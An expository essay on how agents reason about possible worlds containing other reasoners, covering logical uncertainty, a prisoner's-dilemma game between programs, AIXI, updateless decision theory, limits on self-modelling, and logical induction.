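# How agents represent possible worlds they cannot describe in full, when those worlds contain other reasoners

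## Possible worlds, logical uncertainty and the problem of other reasoners

In decision theory, a possible world is a complete way things might be, as far as some agent can tell. An agent can list the worlds it has not ruled out, give each a probability, work out what each available act would lead to in each world, and pick the act with the best probability-weighted result. Most formal accounts of rational choice use this procedure. It requires the agent to describe each world well enough to work out what an act would lead to, which becomes hard when the world contains another agent choosing by the same method. A full description of such a world would include the other agent's list of possible worlds, and those worlds would contain the first agent. Work on this problem comes from decision theory, game theory, epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge) and, more recently, research that treats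 agents as computer programs.

### Deciding by possible worlds

The weighted result is called expected utility. *Causal Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The states that generate those outcomes must be mutually exclusive and together cover every case. The entry opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing.

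The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities and probabilities to the case. Passing has utility 1 if the student has studied and 5 if she has not. Failing has utility −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. She expects to pass with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying then has expected utility 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. She should study, even though not studying has higher utility whether she passes or fails.

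Two states are enough for the student because she cares only about whether she passes, although "she passes" covers an enormous number of detailed worlds. Problems in which the agent's own reasoning matters need a stricter definition of a world. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats each possible world as a program whose run produces that world's history. This world program calls the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine, gives it the agent's memories and observations, and continues with the answer it returns. To choose an answer, the agent considers how the world programs would continue after each one, and returns the answer with the highest expected utility given its preferences over the runs. Dai acknowledged that predicting a program's run can be very hard, and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the agent with beliefs about how the programs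 will run.

### Not knowing the world and not knowing what follows

That gap marks a second kind of uncertainty, which the student did not face. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the difference with a black box that has one input chute and two output chutes. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine (a needlessly elaborate contraption) takes a ball and drops it into one of the output chutes. A reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box has *empirical uncertainty*: several machines fit what she has seen, and looking inside would help. Another reasoner may know exactly which machine it is but still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to trace. She has *logical uncertainty*, which means she does not know what follows from what she already knows. She needs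 to reason further, since observing the design again would give her no new information.

The same can be true of a whole universe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions, and so be certain which world it is in, while remaining uncertain about most of what happens there.

Standard theory covers only empirical uncertainty. It assumes *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate such an agent with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every game he might be playing in his head. He may be unsure which game it is, but he knows what each one would do when he presses a button.

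The assumption is difficult to remove because it comes with the use of possible worlds. In epistemic logic, an agent knows a sentence when it is true in every world she has not ruled out. Suppose she knows φ, and φ implies ψ. Then ψ is true wherever φ is, including in all her remaining worlds, so she counts as knowing ψ even if the shortest proof runs to a thousand pages. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) writes this principle as "if φ → ψ and Kφ, then Kψ", where K means "the agent knows that", and credits Hintikka's 1962 book with identifying the problem. Sixty years of work in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, have produced many alternatives, but the textbook systems keep the idealisation. In S5, a familiar logic of idealised knowledge, a knower still knows every valid formula, as *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes, and reasoners with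 limited resources need other logics, including some that admit impossible worlds.

In probability theory, a coherent reasoner must give a statement at least as much probability as she gives to anything that implies it. The output of a program that halts follows from the program's code and the rules for running it, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of those must also be certain of the output. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states more generally that reasoners whose beliefs respect basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about logical facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) traces this observation back at least to Good in 1950.

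A reasoner who is not omniscient therefore has to keep some impossible worlds on her list, such as one where the known machine drops the ball into the chute it never uses. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a limited reasoner could admit any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and reject it as soon as she finds a contradiction. This is why the definition of a possible world needs the words "as far as some agent can tell". Deciding how much probability to give such worlds is a separate, hard problem.

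### The helping game

A small game involves both logical uncertainty and other agents. Alice and Bob are in separate places and cannot communicate. Each may pay 1 to give the other 3, and cares only about their own total. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob helps | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Alice refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each gain 1 by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both help than if both refuse.

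Let Alice and Bob also be programs. Each has the other's source code but can't finish running it before it has to choose. Write a = 1 if Alice's program outputs "help" and a = 0 if it outputs "refuse", and define b in the same way for Bob. Apart from the two agents' code, the world program is a few lines long: run Alice, run Bob, pay Alice 3b − a and pay Bob 3a − b. Alice can be certain that this is her world and still not know what she will be paid. Her uncertainty about Bob is logical, because his code already fixes b, just as the design of the machine fixes the chute.

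Suppose that Alice conditions on her own act. She asks how probable it is that Bob helps given that she helps (call this p), and how probable it is given that she refuses (call this q). Helping has an expected payoff of 3p − 1 and refusing has 3q. Helping is better when

3p − 1 > 3q, that is, when p − q > 1/3.

So she helps when her helping raises the probability that Bob helps by more than one third, however likely he is to help overall. If p = 0.4 and q = 0.05, Bob will probably refuse, but her expected payoff is still higher if she helps (0.2) than if she refuses (0.15). If p = 0.95 and q = 0.7, Bob will probably help, but her expected payoff is higher if she refuses (2.1) than if she helps (1.85).

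Here "raises" means that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, since nothing she does can affect him. One event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss makes heads on the next more probable. In the helping game, the evidence comes from the resemblance between the programs. If Bob runs an exact copy of Alice's code on matching input, p is 1 and q is 0. If Alice thinks Bob will match her with probability 0.8 whatever she chooses, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so helping has an expected payoff of 1.4, compared with 0.6 for not helping. What she should believe is much less clear when the resemblance is partial. Soares and Fallenstein ask what counts as an identical copy if the other agent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time, and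 they leave the question open.

The threshold of one third is an instance of an older result. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, described two prisoners who may each take a thousand dollars, and who each receive a million if the other declines the thousand. This is the helping game with different stakes. Lewis argued that it is also Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will decline a visible thousand. A partner who tends to think as the agent does can take the place of the predictor.

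Lewis let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. He took the agent's degrees of belief that the partner will make the same choice if the agent takes the thousand and if the agent declines it, and called their average the *average estimated reliability*. An agent who conditions on the act prefers to decline exactly when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2. With Lewis's stakes, that threshold is 0.5005, barely above chance. In the helping game, r is 1/3, so the threshold is 2/3. The average there is (p + 1 − q)/2, so the condition is again p − q > 1/3, and helping requires considerably more resemblance between agent and partner than declining did in Lewis's game.

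Lewis would have refused, however alike the two partners were. If Alice counts only the causal effects of her act, she must use the same probability of Bob's help, say s, for both options. Her expected payoff is then 3s − 1 if she helps and 3s if she refuses, so refusing is better by 1 at every value of s.

The two ways of calculating belong to rival theories. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, using probabilities conditional on the act. Under *causal decision theory*, the probabilities reflect only what the act would cause. *Updateless decision theory*, which grew out of Dai's proposal, has the agent adopt the policy that looks best from a prior standpoint. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a policy as a "mapping from observations to actions". Philosophers have argued over the evidential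 and causal answers to Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says no consensus is in sight. The problem of modelling Bob remains whichever theory is right, because an agent following any of them needs some way to form beliefs about what his program does.

The evidential sum in particular depends on Alice's inability to finish the computation. If she could run Bob's program to the end, p and q would both be 1 or both be 0, and with no gap between them she would refuse. A logically omniscient Alice who has her own source code also knows what she will do. If she knows that she will refuse, the probability that she helps is 0, and p, which is the probability that both help divided by the probability that Alice helps, becomes 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant warn that dropping omniscience does not by itself fix this problem, since an agent with limited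 powers may also come to know its own action before it acts.

### How much of Bob to put in the model

So far we have taken p and q as given. Alice has to get them from some model of Bob, and she runs into trouble whether or not that model includes his reasoning.

Suppose she leaves it out. The four cells of the table are then her four possible worlds, and each records what Bob does but not how he came to do it. She still needs probabilities, so she might use the fact that 60% of programs roughly like this one help. Her own choice is then no evidence about Bob's, so p and q are both 0.6, and she refuses because the expected payoff is 1.8, compared with 0.8 for helping. She would also refuse if Bob were a line-by-line copy of her, because this crude model omits the one thing that could have made p and q differ.

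To get a gap, Alice has to represent something of how Bob decides, and Bob decides by thinking about Alice. He has her source code, and if he reasons as she does, he is trying to estimate how probable it is that she helps given that he does. A detailed model of Bob must therefore contain a model of Alice, which in turn contains a model of Bob. The most direct approach is for each agent to run the other's program and see what it does, but Demski and Garrabrant describe how this leads to an infinite loop. Alice's run of Bob's program reaches the point where it runs hers, that run reaches the point where it runs Bob's, and so on, so neither program ever returns an answer. A faster computer would get Alice through more layers in the same time, but she would never reach a last one.

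## Why an agent can list worlds that it cannot describe in full

Alice can write the world program of the helping game in a few lines and still not know what she will be paid. Having the program only lets her *name* the world. To *describe* it, she would need its whole history, which includes every state from start to finish. She could get that description by running the program, which is what it means to *compute* the world. An agent can be very good at naming worlds even if it is very bad at describing or computing them.

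### Naming, describing and computing

An agent can list the computable worlds with a few lines of code. Every program for a given computer is a string of 0s and 1s, so a loop that prints 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on will eventually print any program, including one for each computable world.

Some very large worlds also have short names. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Conway's Game of Life as its example of a world that could contain agents. The game is played out on an infinite grid of black and white cells, where the same rule determines every cell's next colour from only its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. A few lines of text can name a Life world by giving the rule and a small starting pattern. Yet the grid can simulate a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), so a Life world could contain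 programs like Alice and Bob.

Working out what happens in such a world is harder. The colour of one cell one step ahead depends on 9 cells, and its colour two steps ahead depends on 25. For k steps the number is (2k + 1)², so a single cell's colour a thousand steps ahead depends on about four million cells.

Memory limits what an agent can describe, and time limits what it can compute. For example, a program might count in binary up to 2²⁰⁰. Alice could store any one of its states in about 200 bits, but she could not store its full history, which has roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ entries. No physical computer would finish the count. Alice still knows how it ends because the pattern is simple, but no method finds such a shortcut for every program. Such a method could determine whether any given program halts, which Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do.

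Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a smaller example. Someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the product. The product determines the two primes, so on the standard possible-worlds account the agent already knows them, whether or not it has a computer. Wolpert calls this absurd. Similarly, Alice has something that determines Bob's choice, but she has not worked out what the choice is. The same is true of most of what the worlds on her list contain.

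### AIXI and the missing entry on its list

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing an action at step k, when the interaction ends at step m:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" or "Σ" show what it ranges over. At each step the agent sends an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. U is a universal machine, and the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, meaning every program that would return exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

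The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the probability of producing q by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program gets 1/8,192. If only those two were consistent with everything AIXI had seen, it would give them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the weights of the programs that would produce it and multiplies the sum by that future's total reward. It then works backwards from step m, choosing the best action at each of its own turns and summing over what the environment might return.

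To compute the last sum, AIXI must determine which programs produce a given sequence. Some programs run forever without producing it, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. So no program can implement AIXI, and because its list contains only programs, AIXI is not on it.

This matters when a world contains a second AIXI agent. If Alice and Bob were both AIXI agents, no program could compute their world, because it would have to compute what AIXI does. Alice would then consider every computable world but not the one she was in. A program could use a table of responses to match Bob's moves over any fixed number of rounds, but Alice would give it a tiny weight because of its length, and the table would contain none of his reasoning. Later, reflective versions of AIXI avoid this problem by changing what the programs on the list may consult.

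A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of one chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, argued that many ideal theories have the same gap. Let S be the set of strategies that an agent could carry out, and let R be the rule "find the best strategy in S, given your observations, and follow it". R is usually not in S. The commenter concluded that calling a good practical agent an approximation to R is misleading, because such an agent is one member of S and does not search the others. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every chess player and weights their advice by past success, but she is not following that procedure even roughly.

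Another commenter replied that searching the whole game tree would be ideal but is infeasible, yet a search a few moves deep, with a simple evaluation of the final positions, plays decent chess. The first reader answered that any ideal can be approximated in many ways, some good and some bad, and the ideal gives no way to tell them apart. The chess example shows that an impossible procedure can suggest a workable one, but it doesn't guarantee that AIXI will do so for an agent that is part of its environment.

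### Dai's updateless agent

Dai's agent also has a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on. Unlike AIXI, it is meant to be a program, and the worlds on its list can call its own code. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version of the calculation, in which the agent considers every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs and computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

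The sum runs over execution histories E, which are ways the world programs might run. U(E) is the value the agent places on E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements the mapping f. The agent finds the mapping with the highest total, and only then looks at its actual input X and returns the mapping's output for X.

M is Dai's "mathematical intuition". The helping game has two mappings (help and refuse) and four histories, one for each cell of the table. M supplies p and q, the probabilities that Bob helps given each of Alice's acts, so either act can be best, depending on M. M takes the place of all the computation that Alice could not do. Alice can use the formula to choose an act once she has beliefs about Bob's program, but it doesn't include a method for forming those beliefs.

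The formula also needs more description than it first appears to. An agent with 100-bit inputs and two possible outputs has 2^(2¹⁰⁰) mappings to compare. A world program that never halts has an infinite history, which no agent can store. The agent must use a finite stand-in for E, such as another program or a set of axioms about the run, which again names E without describing it in full.

An agent may know only part of a world program. Alice, for example, might know the payoff rules but have seen only some of Bob's code. One suggestion, from online discussion of Dai's theory, is to replace the partly known program with all the complete programs that fit what she knows. Each program on her list is then fully specified, and the formula doesn't change.

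Alice can name the possible worlds by listing the programs Bob might be running, even if there are infinitely many, because one program with an extra parameter can stand for the whole list. But the list doesn't help her much in deciding what to do. If she is missing 200 bits of Bob's code, there are 2²⁰⁰ versions of Bob, and to weigh her options she needs to know what each of them would do. Listing the programs doesn't tell her what they output. Even when she has all of Bob's code and the list has only one program, she still doesn't know whether he helps.

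### Counting memory states

A cleverer way of storing descriptions cannot in general let an agent describe every possible world in full, because its memory may have too few states. An agent with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ memory states, and surroundings that hold m bits can be in 2ᵐ states. When m is larger than n, at least two states of the surroundings must share a memory state. With 10 bits of memory and 20 bits outside, there are 1,024 memory states for 1,048,576 states of the surroundings, an average of 1,024 for each memory state. A different code changes which states of the surroundings share a memory state, but it cannot give each one its own.

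If an agent is part of the world it describes, a complete description must also include the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a self-model with every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent. It would leave no room in memory for anything else.

Lewandowski and colleagues build a formal setting in which an agent is always smaller than its environment. The environment can simulate any algorithm and, like the Game of Life, applies one local rule everywhere. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of this environment. It has input cells, output cells and an internal state, and the environment's rule carries out the agent's computation. They prove that the size of the internal state limits the agent's capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. A bigger agent has a higher limit.

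They also define interactivity as the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's future behaviour from scratch, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given its past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour. An agent that maximises a practical version of interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

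In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, so there was no outside world for it to be ignorant of. Deep nonlinear networks still failed to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained it and did better as they grew. Capacity can therefore limit an agent even when it has only its own behavior to model. The result about learning is narrower because it depends on the goal. An agent with a simpler goal might settle on a fixed policy without doing any worse.

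### A program that contains its own code

Another reader of *Embedded World-Models* doubted that an embedded agent can never hold an exact model of its environment. A good argument for this doubt starts with *quining*, a technique for writing programs that contain their own source code. The programmer writes a text with a gap and includes an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the text. Carrying out the instruction produces the complete program, including the instruction, without storing a copy of the program inside a copy of itself. Demski and Garrabrant use quining in one of their own examples, where an agent and its universe each refer to the other's code.

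We can apply the same trick to a world. We describe everything except the places where the agent stores its model, and leave those places blank. Then we compress that description and put the compressed version in the blanks. If the compressed version fits, the agent holds an exact definition of a world that includes the agent and its model.

Even with the limit set by the count, an agent may be able to represent its own world exactly if that world has a short definition. With 10 bits of memory and 20 bits outside, at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible surroundings, or about 0.1%, can each have their own memory state. The agent cannot represent all of them separately, but it lives in only one. In a Life world that grew from a small pattern, it would need the rule, the pattern and enough information to specify its position in the grid and the current time step.

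An agent can have an exact, finite definition of its own world, and building one need not start a regress. So the claim that "an agent can't fit inside its own head" is too strong if it is about naming. But the agent still has to use the definition to work out what happens, and being inside the world makes that harder.

Suppose that at step T of her world, Alice starts running the world's program from the beginning, and each simulated step takes her c steps, where c is at least 1. After she has simulated t steps, the world has reached step T + ct, which is later than t. She never catches up with the present, so she never sees Bob's next move before he makes it. She could save time by starting from a recent state, but she would need a full description of that state, and by the earlier count, she generally has no room for one. Shortcuts may get her particular facts sooner. Without them, knowing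 exactly which world she is in leaves her as uncertain about Bob as before.

Even unlimited computing power would not remove every obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and make sure the road does not follow it, so any map will be wrong because it affects where the road goes.

Wolpert proves a general version. An *inference device* is a pair of functions over the possible histories of the universe: X gives the device's setup, including the question it considers, and Y gives its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?" Wolpert shows that every device fails to infer some quantity, because a device asked whether it will answer "no" to that very question is wrong whichever answer it gives. Adding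 a second device to infer what the first cannot doesn't help, because the pair counts as a new device, which also fails to infer something.

Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. In his example, Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes" at a certain moment, and Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes" at that moment. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

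These theorems hold even in a finite universe and even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine, so quining and compression do not get around them. They rule out guaranteed correctness, but Alice needs only probabilities. One device may still infer the other, and two devices may infer each other if their setups depend on one another.

### When the true world is not on the list

Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability, and then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that gave higher probability to what happened. *Realizability* is the assumption that the prior gives the true world some positive probability. This assumption fails when AIXI faces another AIXI. It also fails when an agent's hypotheses are detailed descriptions small enough to fit in its memory, but a detailed description of the true world would not fit.

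One guarantee survives without realizability. Let π(h) be the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and let h(e) be the probability that h gives to the evidence e. The agent's own probability for e is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so it is at least π(h) × h(e). Taking logarithms to base 2,

log 1/P(e) ≤ log 1/h(e) + log 1/π(h).

The left side is the agent's total prediction loss, and the right side is the loss of h plus a constant. For a program of length ℓ with weight 2^(−ℓ), the constant is ℓ bits. Over its whole life, the agent therefore loses at most 10 bits more than a predictor with a 10-bit program. This is why Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI need not assume a computable world. Whatever the world is, AIXI's predictions compete well with those of every computable predictor.

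Demski and Garrabrant list other possible failures: beliefs that swing forever, probabilities that do not match frequencies, bad estimates of averages and hidden variables, and mistaken causal structure. Beliefs can swing forever if, for example, a coin is fair but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 2/3 and that it has probability 1/3, and starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so after H heads and T tails the odds are 2^(H−T). With a fair coin, H − T wanders without limit in both directions, so the agent will often be nearly certain of one of these false hypotheses, and it will switch forever between odds of more than a thousand to one in favour of 2/3 and more than a thousand to one in favour of 1/3.

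The surviving guarantee covers predictions and implies little about decisions. It measures loss on observations the agent receives, while a choice also depends on what would have followed from the options it did not take. If Alice plays the helping game many times and always refuses, she can test her estimate of q, the probability that Bob helps given that she refuses, but not her estimate of p, the probability that he helps given that she helps. She needs both to decide. Unlike the prediction guarantee, the known results on how well AIXI acts assume realizability. If the environment is drawn from AIXI's own prior, AIXI gets the highest expected reward almost by definition. A variant that randomises some of its actions does as well as possible in the long run in environments that behave like a Turing machine with access to coin tosses.

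When the world contains other learners, realizability corresponds to a condition that game theorists call a *grain of truth*, which means that each player's prior gives some positive probability to how the others really behave. Demski and Garrabrant note that in games this assumption may be inconsistent, not just unrealistic, because what each player does depends on what the others expect. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players cannot both predict each other and both win.

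Quining sometimes lets an agent put the true world on its list, but this does not make Bayesian learning work for a limited agent. To update, the agent must know what probability each hypothesis assigns to what it has just seen. Suppose Alice lists two world programs that differ only in Bob's code, and then sees Bob refuse to help. If one version of Bob would have helped, she should drop it. But she cannot work out what each version would have done, so she does not know which to drop and her list stays the same.

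## Giving probabilities to facts not yet computed

Alice needs a probability for the sentence "Bob's program outputs 'help'" before she has time to run the program. Bob's code already determines the answer, and ordinary probability theory gives every theorem probability 1, so it allows her only 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* that the same rule requires a perfect Bayesian to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

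No program can meet this standard for arithmetic as a whole. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probability functions that give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) and that give "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever the axioms show that A and B cannot both be true. Suppose a program could compute such a function. Then another program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one or its negation so that the joint probability of all accepted sentences stays above zero. The accepted sentences would be consistent with the axioms and would settle every question in arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can produce such a list.

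The best remaining option is a function that a program can approach in the limit. The program prints an endless series of estimates that settles on the right probability, but nobody can tell how close any given estimate is. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite reasoners. Alice's difficulty with Bob is milder, because running his program would eventually give her the answer, but she needs a sensible probability to use until then.

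### Weaker standards of coherence

One way to assign a probability to a fact not yet computed is to include impossible worlds among those the agent considers. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1975) defended the possible-worlds account of knowledge, which he had advocated since 1962, against its critics. He accepted that logical omniscience is "obviously mistaken" as an assumption about real people. He therefore admitted worlds that are logically impossible but look consistent to anyone who reasons only to a limited depth.

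*Possible Worlds*, Hazen's post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, connects this proposal with the "urn models" that Veikko Rantala published in the same journal volume. An urn model treats "every" and "some" as draws from an urn whose contents may change between draws. The sentence "every ball is red, and whichever ball you draw first, you can then draw one that is not red" is a contradiction if the contents stay the same, but it is true if the urn holds only red balls at first and someone adds a blue one after the first draw. A reasoner who can look only one draw ahead does not notice the contradiction.

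How much a reasoner can work out is a modelling choice. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* describes the general task as finding a balance between idealisation and the logical abilities that a system gives its agents. Adding worlds to Alice's list still doesn't determine how she should divide her probability between those where Bob helps and those where he refuses.

The usual argument for coherence is the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a reasoner with incoherent probabilities will accept and that is certain to lose her money. On the strict version of this argument, a bookie needs only to know a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose Alice pays 0.60 for a ticket that is worth 1 if Bob helps. If the bookie has already run Bob's program and seen him refuse, Alice is certain to lose her 0.60. *Logical Induction* recounts that Ian Hacking, in 1967, and others relaxed the rule so that an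 implication constrains a reasoner's probabilities only once she has proved it. The relaxed rule permits Alice's 0.60, but it would also permit 0.99 or 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what her probabilities should be before she has a proof.

Haim Gaifman's 2004 approach requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences. Suppose Alice's set contains "Bob helps", "Bob refuses", and the fact that he does exactly one of these. Her probabilities for the first two must add up to 1, such as 0.6 and 0.4. She then notices that Bob helps whenever a subroutine in his code returns "yes". If she adds "the subroutine returns 'yes'" to the set and gives it 0.7, she must raise "Bob helps" to at least 0.7. If she kept adding sentences until the set covered every step of Bob's run, coherence would force her probability that he helps to 0 or 1. With a small set she avoids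 that work, but 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 are then all coherent, and coherence gives her no way to choose among them.

Mercier and colleagues suggest returning to impossible worlds and defining probabilities over sets of sentences that need not be consistent. They would require only that an agent who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. They have not worked the idea out, and on its own it would barely constrain what Alice may believe about Bob before she has learned anything relevant.

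### A market in sentences

Logical induction limits which probabilities Alice can assign by evaluating them over an endless series of questions. It treats each sentence as a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Alice's probability for the sentence is the price at which she must buy or sell that share. Her prices are bad if someone with limited computing power could make unlimited money by trading with her at those prices.

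A *deductive process* releases theorems day by day, and Dₙ is the finite set it has released by day n. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day Alice publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and a program must be able to compute her prices. In the version that *Logical Induction* constructs, only finitely many prices are nonzero on any given day, so she could list those.

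A *trader* is a rule that produces an order for each day, based on the prices up to and including that day's. It can sell shares it doesn't own. An order to buy 3 shares of one sentence at 0.40 and sell 2 shares of another at 0.30 costs 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60. Only *efficiently computable* traders matter, meaning a program can write down the rule for day n's order in time polynomial in n. The size of an order must also vary continuously with the prices.

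The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and Alice may not know that for a long time. Consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything in Dₙ true. These assignments are the worlds that the process has not ruled out by day n. Many of them are impossible worlds, since they contain contradictions that the process has yet to expose. Let Tᵢ be the trader's order on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of everything it holds on day n if W is the true world. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

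{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W not ruled out by Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

A trader can make money even if nobody ever finds out what Bob does. Suppose Alice prices "Bob helps" at 0.20 and "Bob refuses" at 0.30, and the process has already proved that he does one or the other. A trader who buys one share of each pays 0.50 for shares worth at least 1 in every remaining world. If Alice repeats these prices every day, the trader gains at least 0.50 a day without risk. A bookie who has secretly run Bob's program can also win a bet against her, but a single finite gain doesn't violate the criterion. By allowing such gains, logical induction weakens the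 Dutch book standard enough for a limited reasoner to meet it.

### Finding the prices

Alice has to set prices that traders will react to, which makes the problem circular. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. If a trader could buy it at every price below 0.50 and sell it at every other price, no price would make the trader stop. Orders must therefore vary continuously with price, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

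For a single trader, the algorithm in *Logical Induction* uses a rule that moves each price in the direction of the trader's order:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

The rule is continuous and always returns prices between 0 and 1, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost 1 and sells only shares that already cost 0, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm then searches for fractions close enough to this fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, which keeps its total gain below 1 forever.

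The algorithm merges all the efficiently computable traders into one. It lists them and lets the kth start trading on day k. It copies each trader with budgets of b = 1, 2, 3, …, and shrinks a copy's orders whenever the copy might otherwise lose more than its budget. Each copy gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so together the copies can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b, which is 2. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would gain without limit, and its weighted gains would eventually far exceed that loss of 2. The merged trader would then exploit the market too, which the fixed-point prices prevent.

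Suppose the first two traders on the list care about only one sentence, with price v. One orders 0.8 − v shares and the other orders 0.2 − v. If no budget binds, their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the merged order is 0.45 − 0.75v. This is zero at v = 0.6, where the first trader's copies buy 0.1 of a share and the second's sell 0.1. The price is a weighted average of the two traders' opinions. A trader that keeps losing will use up its smaller budgets and have less influence on the price.

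### What the guarantees cover

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the guarantees in *Logical Induction* by assuming that the prices repeatedly fail to reflect some pattern, then constructing a trader that would profit from the mistake.

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges. The limits obey the ordinary laws of probability, and the limit for every theorem is 1. Mercier and colleagues showed that no program can compute these limits, so a logical inductor can only approach them. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

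The more useful guarantees apply before there is a proof. If a fast program can write out an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long its proof is. A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms cannot prove this in general. Over time, the market will still give a price of nearly 1 to the claim that the output on each new input is one of these three, long before anyone could finish the run. The prices of the three outputs will also add up to nearly 1, even if there is no way to predict which one is correct.

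For a series of sentences with no usable pattern, prices approach the fraction that are true. Suppose the sentence for day n is "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing these digits is infeasible. The sentences are easy to write down, and presumably about one in ten is true. If the price stays at 0.15, a trader who sells one share in each of 1,000 sentences receives 150 and eventually pays out about 100. If it stays at 0.05, a trader who buys those shares pays 50 and eventually receives about 100. Either trader could repeat this forever, so the price has to approach 0.10.

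The trader must let some bets settle before placing more, though. Until the process has reached the digits, there are worlds in which every one of them is a 7, so a seller that kept adding open bets would have no limit on its possible losses. The guarantee also assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten. The price for each digit still goes to 0 or 1 once the process has determined that digit.

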